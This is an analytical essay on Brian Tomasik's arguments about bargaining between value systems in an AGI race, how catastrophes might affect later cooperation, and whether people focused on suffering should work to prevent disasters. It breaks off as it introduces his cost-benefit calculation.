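# Brian Tomasik on Catastrophes, AI Arms Races and the Prospects for Compromise

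## Tomasik's aims and what he means by compromise

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering in people, in animals and in computer programs that might one day be able to suffer. In a group of essays he began in 2013, he asked how disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics or economic collapse would affect the values of the people who survive them and go on to build advanced AI. Others who worry about these disasters mostly think about the deaths, and some think about human extinction. Tomasik's answer depends on whether groups that want different things can still strike bargains.

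Tomasik took a degree in computer science at Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, until 2013. That year, as he recounts on his personal page, *Brian Tomasik*, he helped to start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and Tomasik still advises it, according to the entry *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The eight essays by Tomasik on cooperation and peace are these, in the order in which he began them:

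- *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (24 February 2013; last revision 4 December 2017)
- *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents* (4 June 2013; last substantial revision 17 October 2013)
- *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (26 July 2013; last revision 18 February 2018)
- *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (fall 2013; last revision 5 February 2016)
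- *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (23 October 2013; last revision 21 December 2015)
- *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (5 December 2013; last revision 29 February 2016)
- *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (3 January 2014; last revision 7 June 2016)
- *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (16 January 2014; last revision 17 October 2017)

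Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering is the only aim, or by far the most important one. It is the strictest of the suffering-focused views, which are moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. People with such views worry especially about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Space colonisation could cause such suffering, and so could running vast numbers of computations that suffer.

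Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Tomasik assumes that whoever builds it first could gain decisive power. In the essay on catastrophic risks, he compares AGI to nuclear weapons and writes that the first builder "can literally take over the world". Much of what follows depends on that assumption.

### Why bargain with people who want something else

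People who care only about suffering are rare, so if a race for AGI ends with one faction in charge of everything, it probably won't be theirs. Compromise, in Tomasik's sense, is an arrangement in which parties with different values share control of an outcome instead of competing for all of it. He insists that the case for it doesn't depend on sympathy with the other side. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik says he has serious reservations about colonising space, but he would let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they would accept safeguards against suffering.

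Such deals look possible because other people may lose little from the change a suffering reducer wants. Suppose a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective learning algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses it values most, and much of the suffering stops.

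Tomasik also suggests that negative utilitarians are easy to satisfy, since they need only some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering and don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because they want suffering to be absent everywhere, which depends on what everyone else does with their own resources. His comparison with pollution works better. Other factions run computations that suffer, and the negative utilitarians give them stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled in exchange for switching to computations that don't suffer but need slightly more resources.

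The prospect of meeting again is another reason to cooperate. In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, Tomasik imagines a university fair at which one club promotes the text editor Emacs and another promotes its rival, Vi. Each club values a signup for itself at 1 and a signup for its rival at −0.5. If both clubs help with the general organising, each gets 10. If both work only on their own booths, each gets 7.5. If one helps while the other works on its own booth, the helper gets −2.5 and the other gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each club does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both help.

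But the fair is held again next year, and a club that shirked can expect the others to do the same. Tomasik's rule of thumb is to help other value systems when doing so takes little sacrifice, and to stop if they take advantage. He concedes in *Gains from Trade* that the AGI race itself "amounts to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma", so repetition can encourage cooperation only in the many smaller choices along the way.

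### The ecologists and the animal welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, two ideologies race to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Each side values total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. If both are equally likely to win, each side's expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is 50.

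Now suppose the ecologists care more about species diversity and big, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some animals of every species and add robot animals or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this guaranteed deal at about 60, compared with 50 for the gamble.

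The essay's appendix turns this into a bargaining model, in which *x* is the welfarists' result and *y* is the ecologists'. The best available deals lie on a curve called the frontier, which Tomasik illustrates with the formula *y* = 100 − *x*²/100. Without a bargain, each side expects a result of 100 times its chance of winning. These expected results are the disagreement point, and neither side will accept less. Many deals on the frontier would still benefit both sides, so he chooses among them using the mathematician John Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

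If the ecologists have an 80% chance and the welfarists 20%, the quantity to maximise is (*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100). Setting its derivative to zero gives 3*x*² − 40*x* − 2000 = 0, so *x* is 33.3 and *y* is 88.9. Tomasik tabulated the product in steps of two and found a maximum around (34, 88). His arithmetic is correct, and the small difference comes from the coarse steps. For equal odds, the same method gives 3*x*² − 100*x* − 5000 = 0.

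| Chance of winning (welfarists, ecologists) | Value without a deal | Value with the Nash deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 60.8, 63.1 | 10.8, 13.1 |
| 20%, 80% | 20, 80 | 33.3, 88.9 | 13.3, 8.9 |

Compromise therefore guarantees the weaker side a third of what it wants, instead of a one-in-five chance of getting everything. The stronger side also does better. Even at equal odds, the two sides' results differ slightly because the curve is lopsided. Near the solution, each unit the welfarists give up gains the ecologists about 1.2 units. The figures don't estimate anything real, since they follow from a formula chosen for convenience, and another curve would give different shares.

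The role of power does carry over to other curves. The welfarists fall from 60.8 to 33.3 between the two rows only because their odds are worse, not because their cause is less just or the animals suffer less. Tomasik says outright that such bargains follow "might makes right", whatever people's intuitions about fairness and equal votes. The animals have no share of their own and count only as far as somebody with power cares about them.

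Expected future power matters as well as present power, so a small movement with room to grow should not settle too early for too little. Tomasik compares such a movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and he recognizes that holding out can go badly. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### Parties with nothing to gain from sharing

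The gains in those calculations come entirely from the curve in the frontier. If the frontier were straight, so that *x* + *y* = 100, any deal that gave one side more than its expected share would give the other side less. Tomasik acknowledges this in a footnote. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips might face one that wants only staples and has half as much power. If both are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a sure thing and a gamble with the same average outcome equally, the paperclip maker values a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of getting everything, so neither agent has a reason to bargain.

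The case is less common than it looks because rivals seldom want exactly the same resources. A paperclip maker needs planets with iron and carbon, while someone who wants to simulate happy minds needs stars for energy, so the two can trade even if both are risk-neutral. There might also be a staple design with room for a paperclip inside, which the staple maker could offer to use in return for more than its one-third share.

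Increasing returns are worse for the theory. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Using all the matter *M* within reach would be worth *M*² to this agent, so it would rather take an even chance of winning everything, worth *M*²/2, than a guaranteed half of the matter, worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but gives little support for this, and it is not hard to imagine someone who wants one enormous thing built.

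Offering people money to give way on sacred values, such as those at stake in disputes over abortion or holy land, tends to make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik mentions Iran's nuclear programme as a modern example. People seem more willing to give up one sacred value in exchange for another. A deal may still exist in such cases, but the parties will not find it by measuring everything in a single common currency.

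Tomasik's calculations also omit the losses from fighting, which would strengthen his case. If the paperclip maker and the staple maker would each lose 5 units by fighting, avoiding the fight gives them 10 units to divide, even though their frontier is straight. In a race for AGI, the loss might come from a rushed, badly built system that neither side wanted. Even the agent with increasing returns could then prefer an agreed lottery to a contest, provided that the loser accepts the result.

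### Why people fight when a bargain exists

Tomasik recognizes that if deals are so often available, wars should rarely happen. Bull seals should not fight either, since two evenly matched males could split a harem of a hundred cows equally and avoid injury. He turns to the literature on war for help with this difficulty.

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War uses up lives and resources, so both sides would have been better off agreeing on the final result without fighting. An explanation therefore has to show what kept them from a settlement they both preferred, not just that a leader expected to gain from war. Fearon finds two convincing answers and a weaker third.

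The first obstacle to a deal is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and talking does not settle the matter because they have a motive to exaggerate to get better terms. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each privately put their own chance of winning at 70%. Each will then insist on at least 70, but on Tomasik's curve, a deal that gives the welfarists 70 leaves the ecologists only 51. No deal on this curve satisfies both sides once each rates its chance of winning above about 62%. If the true odds are even, that is an overestimate of only 12 points each, and AI projects that keep their progress secret could easily overestimate their chances by that much.

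The other main obstacle is commitment. Two sides cannot reach a bargain they both like if one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon explains preventive war this way. The rising power would gladly promise restraint in exchange for peace now, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes a less compelling explanation for war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but rivals can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Drawing lots brings back the commitment problem, however, because a loser who still has an army may prefer to fight.

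Commitment looks like the hardest of these problems for AGI. In the 80–20 case, the ecologists prefer a certain 88.9 to a gamble worth 80 before the race is over, but once they have won, they can have 100. If victory brings decisive power, nobody can hold them to the agreement, and the welfarists, foreseeing this, have little reason to stop racing. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to states competing over superhuman AI and also treats commitment as the larger danger, which could lead to pre-emptive war.

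Tomasik knows that enforcement is a weak point. He considers how to police a bargain across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years wide. One round of talks at the centre would take about 110 million years, and a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. Even then, the bargain would require digital minds whose goals stay fixed for billions of years, which he doubts anyone can arrange.

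### A later case for trade, and the problem of threats

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a similar hope through a different argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask how humanity might achieve a "mostly-great" future, one that captures most of the value it could have had, if only a narrow range of futures qualifies. They do not expect people in general to converge on the correct morality and act on it. They think the most likely route is for some people to do so and then trade with the rest. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

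On their account, trade works best when groups want different things. People with common-sense ideals could have the Milky Way, total utilitarians (who want as much wellbeing as possible) could have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly the best future they can conceive. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they can build a society of beings who have both.

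The prospects are much poorer when the value each side gets keeps growing in proportion to its resources and each has its own exact idea of how to use them. Tomasik makes the same point in his footnote, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect this situation to become more common. Very rich people satisfy their easily satisfied wants first, which leaves the wants that can never be fully satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people with similar views can have less to gain from trade than people with different ones. Two people who both prize worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

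They are more hopeful than Tomasik about enforcement, because superintelligent AI might make "iron-clad contracts" possible. That may be right, but the parties need a binding agreement during the race, and the technology that could enforce it arrives at the end.

Threats worry Forethought more. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Tomasik's numbers show how a threat changes a bargain. Suppose the odds are equal again, and the ecologists credibly threaten that if there is no deal and they win, they will create enough extra suffering to make the outcome −100 for the welfarists instead of 0. Suppose also that the threat does not lower the ecologists' own payoff. The welfarists' expected value without a deal drops from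 50 to 0, and the Nash solution moves from (60.8, 63.1) to about (40.8, 83.3). Although nobody has carried out the threat, the welfarists end up with less than the 50 they could expect from a fight without threats.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, on any view that weighs bad things much more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. If people can prevent such threats, trade falls short only for views on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If they cannot, the future could be worse than extinction. Negative utilitarianism gives bad things about as much extra weight as a view can, so the people Tomasik writes for have the most to lose from unrestrained bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied threats in depth, and they do not find it obvious that a legal system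 that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

Tomasik's argument therefore depends on both a bent frontier and parties who can check one another's claims, keep their promises after the balance of power has shifted, and refrain from extortion. Contracts and courts already provide some of this in peaceful societies, which Tomasik contrasts with the "wild west" of AI development. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* he adds that a society with good institutions for cooperation may reach compromises that are unavailable to one without them, however clever its people are. If so, a disaster that broke those institutions could also make those compromises impossible.

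## How catastrophes could make later cooperation harder

Tomasik's argument that disasters would damage the prospects for compromise rests on five premises. He doesn't number them in the essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes, but they are roughly these:

1. Most catastrophes would not kill everyone.
2. They would make war more likely.
3. War speeds up dangerous technology, makes people accept more risk and breeds hostility.
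4. An AGI built in a race between hostile states would serve fewer people's values and cause more suffering.
5. The outcome is not fixed in advance, so what people do now can change it.

If all five premises hold, someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to prevent disasters beyond the suffering they directly cause. But the argument depends on every premise, and Tomasik supports some much better than others.

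### Premise 1: most catastrophes would not kill everyone

Tomasik thinks AGI is the only known technology that would be highly likely to cause extinction. For the other risks, he takes his numbers from the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), which reports the results of an informal questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated at a conference on such risks that July. They asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered, and they left out blank answers that may have meant zero. They tell readers to treat the results with caution.

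In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). Participants worked in teams for several months and tried to persuade one another. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with the medians from 2008. The pathogen figures, which Hadshar reports, come from a separate survey after the tournament. In the 2022 forecasts, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

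| Risk by 2100 | 2008: at least 1 billion dead | 2008: extinction | 2022: over 10% of people dead within five years | 2022: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.0018% |

The 13 nuclear specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, giving an 8% chance of catastrophe and 0.55% of extinction. Both groups, like the 2008 respondents, thought a mass catastrophe much more likely than extinction. For nuclear war, the ratio was 10 to 1 in 2008 and about 54 to 1 among the superforecasters. Superintelligent AI was the exception in 2008, with a median of 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, which fits Tomasik's view that AGI is a special case. Engineered pandemics had the next lowest ratio in the table, and they later played a large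 part in his change of mind about preventing catastrophes.

The individual numbers deserve little trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's later review of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that accuracy on the first 38 questions to come due did not correlate with any particular view of long-run risk. The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

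There are also physical reasons to expect that some people would survive a severe nuclear winter. In an interview on the blog Overcoming Bias, the climate scientist Luke Oman put the chance that it would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He expected survivors to live on fishing and less productive farming, and places like New Zealand to escape the worst of the cold. His estimate relied on humanity's survival of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, and he said the risk would be significantly higher if Toba had cooled the climate less than he assumed.

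The researcher Carl Shulman accepts the premise for today's arsenals but not for every arsenal that states might build. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) points out that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, against about 14,000 when he was writing, and that a richer world could afford far more. This complicates Tomasik's argument, because his later premises predict renewed arms races. A catastrophe that most people survived could therefore lead to a second one that killed most people.

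Tomasik pictures a disaster followed by a race for AGI, but the disaster may come from AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. On these forecasts, the race may well be under way, or over, before the disaster happens.

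### Premise 2: disasters make war more likely

Tomasik offers almost no support for this premise. He reproduces five rows of the 2008 survey and adds that all of these risks seem likely to increase the chance of warfare. But the survey's figures are guesses about how many people each disaster would kill, and they don't cover what the survivors would do next. Two of the five rows are already about war, so the cases that need an argument are pandemics, economic collapse and the like.

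The best evidence on economic collapse concerns elections. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied 20 advanced democracies from 1870 to 2014. The dataset covers more than 800 elections and 100 financial crises, according to VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises*. In the five years after a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to about 13%.

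This is weaker support than it first seems. Funke and colleagues did not see the same shift after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that were not financial, so hardship alone does not seem to produce it. The effect also mostly fades. According to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, far-right voting no longer differs significantly from its historical average a decade after the crisis, although the larger number of parties in parliament persists. Far-right voting is also very different from a war between great powers. Still, a temporary effect might be enough for Tomasik's purposes if states decided how to build AGI during those few years.

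Studies disagree about whether natural disasters make civil war more or less likely. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts, in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (2008), compared countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that disasters raised the risk of civil war, especially in poorer countries with high inequality and slow growth. Rune Slettebak, in *Don't Blame the Weather!* (2012), looked at climate-related disasters such as storms and droughts and found a lower risk of civil war in the countries they hit. One possible explanation is that people unite when threatened.

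Some historical crises have come in clusters. In 2015, the philosopher Nick Beckstead made an argument close to Tomasik's in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. A reader, Colin Rust, replied that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 flu and the Second World War. He also mentioned drought among the causes of the war in Syria. Most of these examples involve war leading to other disasters, but Tomasik's argument depends on other disasters leading to war. That is plausible for some disasters in fragile places, but he states it for all disasters.

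### Premise 3: war speeds technology, raises tolerance of risk and breeds hostility

Tomasik's model for a race to AGI is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money, and he writes that international conflict has always been what led states to develop nuclear weapons. His list runs as follows:

- the Second World War, for the American project and the unfinished German one
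- the Cold War, for the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China
- the conflict with China, for India
- the war of 1971 with India, for Pakistan
- conflicts with its neighbours, for Israel

Pakistan fits, although Tomasik gets a detail wrong. He blames harsh treaty conditions after the war, but Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists to launch the weapons programme in January 1972, before Pakistan and India signed the Simla Agreement that July. The defeat itself is the better explanation. France and India fit less clearly. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that France wanted the bomb largely for its standing as a great power, and that domestic politics was a major reason for India's 1974 test.

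A bigger problem is that the list includes only countries that sought the bomb. Many other countries have fought wars without trying to build nuclear weapons, so the list cannot show how much a war raises the odds that a country will try. It is still hard, given the list, to imagine a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project without a feared enemy, which may be all Tomasik needs to show.

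The effect on AI development also depends on how severe the disaster is. Innovative science happens in relatively few places, as Beckstead notes, and a disaster that hit those places hard could stall progress for decades. A pandemic that frightened rival governments but left their laboratories intact might speed up AGI, while a nuclear war that destroyed the laboratories would probably delay it. Medium-sized disasters are therefore the most likely to lead to a race in the way Tomasik describes. They are also more likely to happen than the worst ones. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045 was 5%, according to the Harvard Kennedy School.

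The evidence on hostility is more surprising. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and behavioural experiments in over 40 countries. People who had lived through war violence tended to cooperate more at the local level afterwards, taking a greater part in community life and behaving more generously in the experiments.

Bauer and colleagues found some indication that violence especially strengthens loyalty to one's own group. If so, the extra cooperation need not promote peace more widely, and it could even harden social divisions and help explain why many countries return to war soon after a conflict ends. An agreement on AGI between, say, the United States and China would require trust in outsiders. If the preference for one's own group is real, these studies support Tomasik, even though their main finding seems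 to contradict him.

### Premise 4: a race would produce a worse AGI

Tomasik expects governments to build AGI, or at least control it, because he doubts the military would leave something so dangerous in private hands. Companies have built the leading systems so far, but his expectation is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute records that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

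Tomasik thinks that in a race, each side would build whatever crude AGI it could get to work. A cautious, cooperative project would have time to incorporate many value systems, including concern for powerless creatures such as "suffering subroutines" (parts of a computer program that might suffer). He guesses that the race future could be worse in expectation by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". He doesn't derive these figures, which span a factor of 100.

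The premise also conflates how carefully people build an AGI with how many people's values it serves. A democracy could win a reckless race and still have to answer to a varied public, while a dictatorship with no rivals could take its time and serve only its leaders. Even in a cooperative project, powerless minds, like the wild animals in Tomasik's bargaining example, would depend on others to care about them. Tomasik admits that even the cooperative future would contain suffering. He claims only that things could get worse by much more than they could get better.

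### Premise 5: the outcome is not fixed in advance

Tomasik takes seriously the idea that intelligent people will eventually find a compromise if everybody gains from it, whatever happens along the way. He cites *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries that include many people in government keep innovating, while countries in which a small group exploits the rest can grow only when they are far from the technological frontier. If they are right, inclusive societies should tend to control the long-run future even after a setback.

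He counters this by pointing to people who seem to have changed the course of the nuclear age. Thomas Schelling proposed safeguards for American nuclear policy that Tomasik believes nobody else would have thought of. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped avert an accidental nuclear war. Anti-nuclear campaigners, who held a huge demonstration on 12 June 1982, may have helped turn Ronald Reagan from a hawk into a dove. Game theory provides a more general reason, since some situations have several stable outcomes, and people's expectations, which depend on culture and history, determine which one they reach.

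Tomasik puts the chance that avoiding an AGI arms race depends on what people do at "definitely above 33%", and probably higher. This too is a guess, and some of his examples support it better than others. Petrov's case shows that luck matters, since no campaigner arranged for him to be on duty that night, but people may be unable to influence an outcome that depends on accidents. Schelling and the campaigners are better examples because they were trying to change policy, though it is hard to know what would have happened without them.

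A small calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on these guesses. This example assumes, for illustration, that a disaster raises the chance of an AGI race by 5 percentage points. Tomasik advises multiplying by one-third for the chance that people's choices matter. If a race makes the future 10% worse, preventing the disaster reduces expected future suffering by about 0.17% of the amount in the cooperative future, which could easily be negligible compared with the disaster's other effects. If a race makes the future 1000% worse, the reduction is about 17%, which would be hard to ignore.

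### Whether present society is unusually humane

Tomasik thinks the present world, though it has plenty wrong with it, is much better than what would probably follow a catastrophe. He relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over thousands of years, through the rise of states, the retreat of slavery and torture, the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945, and the growth of rights for women, minorities and animals. Since history has gone comparatively well so far, Tomasik argues, we should not want the new "roll of the dice" that a catastrophe would bring.

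The period since 1945 is the weakest part of Pinker's case. Large wars are rare and vary widely in size, so long quiet stretches will happen by chance even if the underlying risk stays the same. Aaron Clauset tested this in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. His result does not apply to the end of legal slavery or the spread of voting rights, which arguably matter more to Tomasik's argument because he wants institutions that let people with different values share power.

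Those institutions look less secure than they did when he wrote. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes the rules and institutions behind international stability as "under siege". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. The worse the present gets, the less there is to lose if a catastrophe leads to a different society. Beckstead lists the treatment of animals among the reasons people give for thinking that modern progress may have been bad overall. He disagrees, but a suffering reducer who counts farmed animals might not find the present so humane.

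### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be as humane

If survivors were sure to rebuild much the same society, even a terrible disaster would only be a delay. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks humanity could return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years, provided the survivors could communicate and grow as fast as our farming ancestors did. Hanson does not expect the resources we have used up to matter much. Tomasik tends to agree, but objects that growth may stop if resources fall below some minimum. Shulman also thinks the risk of never recovering from a nuclear war that killed most people is relatively low.

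After a catastrophe, survivors could rebuild their technology without recovering their earlier values. Tomasik thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, since military competition forces societies to improve their weapons and machines whether or not they treat anyone well. Simon Knutsson, another writer on reducing suffering, suggested to him that survivors would have to stop fighting to colonise space, and so might become more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that they might keep order through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to their own group.

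Societies rebuilt after a catastrophe might even be freer. They would have less oil and fewer minerals, and some political scientists think large reserves of these encourage repression. Others think the causation runs the other way, with authoritarian governments extracting their resources faster, so this is only a weak reason for hope.

Shulman thinks the bigger danger from nuclear war may be a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good or bad the future is rather than in whether there is one. A loss of liberal values could matter as much as extinction, or more. Beckstead develops the point by comparing humanity to a sapling that loses 40% of its branches. Even if it survives, an owner who has never grown a tree can't be confident that it will become a great redwood. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. David Christian told Beckstead that some very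 general features of it were essentially inevitable, while Joel Mokyr said that without an unusual scientific culture in Europe, other countries would never have developed technologies such as antibiotics and computers.

History has no good test case either. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each seem to have killed at most 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed perhaps 17–45%, but Rust pointed out that it is usually thought to have helped the survivors in Western Europe, where wages rose and serfdom nearly disappeared. Beckstead replied that rapid progress had not yet begun in the fourteenth century, so the plague could not interrupt it. His reply seems right, but it leaves both sides without evidence about a modern society.

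Beckstead concludes that, AI aside, disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does, because they are much more likely. But he and Tomasik are concerned with different losses. Beckstead wants humanity to realise its potential, preferably including the settlement of space, so he considers permanent stagnation one of the worst outcomes. Someone who fears that space colonisation would spread suffering might welcome stagnation. The two can agree only about cases where survivors do build advanced technology, since they might do so under a worse government and with less care.

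### Ways a disaster might help

Tomasik also acknowledges that catastrophes could make cooperation easier, since rivals often unite against a common enemy. His example is the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete until they became hostile. The researchers then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, and the hostility eased. Climate change might similarly give governments practice in cooperating before they have to deal with AGI.

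The study is weak support for that hope. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes an earlier camp, in 1953, where Sherif's team tried to set two groups of boys against each other. The boys had already made friends, and they turned on the staff instead. Perry also shows how much the adults at Robbers Cave did to stir up the conflict they were studying. Those adults could also invent a shared problem and make sure the boys were able to solve it, whereas people facing a real catastrophe may not be able to solve it.

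A disaster might also slow technology and leave people more time to think about its risks. Soeren Mindermann, another of Beckstead's commenters, imagined a few hundred extra years in which institutions might improve before anyone built advanced AI. Beckstead doubted that a disaster would slow technology more than it slowed social progress. Tomasik is undecided because prosperity also gives people time to reflect and faster technology can bring wisdom sooner.

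Another idea, inoculation, is that a smaller harm now might protect against a larger one later. Beckstead objected that people learn narrow lessons. Pandemic experts still cite the 1918 flu when they argue for better preparation, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Mindermann thought that a disaster caused by a failure to coordinate might teach a broader lesson. Beckstead answered that such failures have probably caused many devastating wars, which don't seem to have made countries any better at coordinating on climate change.

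Tomasik thinks slippery slopes are generally stronger than inoculation, and that wars usually cause more wars. He writes that there would have been no Second World War without the First. He acknowledges that governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent a third. But the war also produced the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own only four years after it ended.

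## Whether people focused on suffering should work to prevent catastrophes

If disasters tend to leave people more hostile and less able to cooperate, then preventing one should mean that a more humane society builds advanced AI. Prevention also makes an advanced society more likely to exist and eventually settle space. Most people who work on catastrophic risks count both effects as benefits. Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering, so he counts the second effect as a harm and has to ask whether it outweighs the first.

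### Why Tomasik expects colonisation to increase suffering

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces, even if humans or their descendants stay in control. This estimate covers only suffering, and he accepts that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most of the animals' offspring would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate enormous numbers of creatures that feel pain. Useful software might contain suffering subroutines that nobody removes because they are efficient. He also allows for sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet.

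Colonisation could reduce suffering if our descendants helped animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that there are many such animals to rescue or that people would pay for the missions. His better argument is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, so a civilisation that captured more of it could run far more minds than the planet's biology ever supported. Even if that civilisation rescued every wild animal within reach, total suffering would probably rise unless the new minds suffered very little.

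Digital minds might suffer very little, since the people who design them have some choice about what they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think designers could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity, so even slight concern for digital minds would greatly reduce their suffering. By putting the figure at 70%, Tomasik is in effect predicting that this concern will often be missing.

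Some people argue for keeping humanity going so that wiser descendants can decide whether to colonise space. Tomasik replies that if most people discovered a huge new source of computing power, they would use it to run more minds, some of them in terrible pain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are far more optimistic about the future, but they also give this argument little weight. They think descendants good enough to call off colonisation for moral reasons would probably have colonised fairly humanely anyway, and bad ones wouldn't call it off.

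### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik discussed the trade-off on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, in a post he updated on 19 March 2013. He wrote that he would press a button that stopped our descendants from colonising the galaxy, but that preventing catastrophes is very different from refusing to press it. Someone who works to prevent nuclear war is mostly preventing wars that humanity would survive, and preventing those wars may make a civilisation that eventually colonises the galaxy less cruel.

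His example uses these guesses:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected value of colonisation (70% chance of −1, 30% chance of +1) | −0.4 |
| Chance that a nuclear winter permanently halts technology | 0.004 |
| Survivable nuclear disasters for each one that halts technology | 40 |
| Chance of a survivable nuclear disaster (0.004 × 40) | 0.16 |
| Reduction in the future's barbarity if people avoid such a disaster | 5% |
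| Chance of colonisation | 0.2 |

He then adds the cost of prevention to the benefit:

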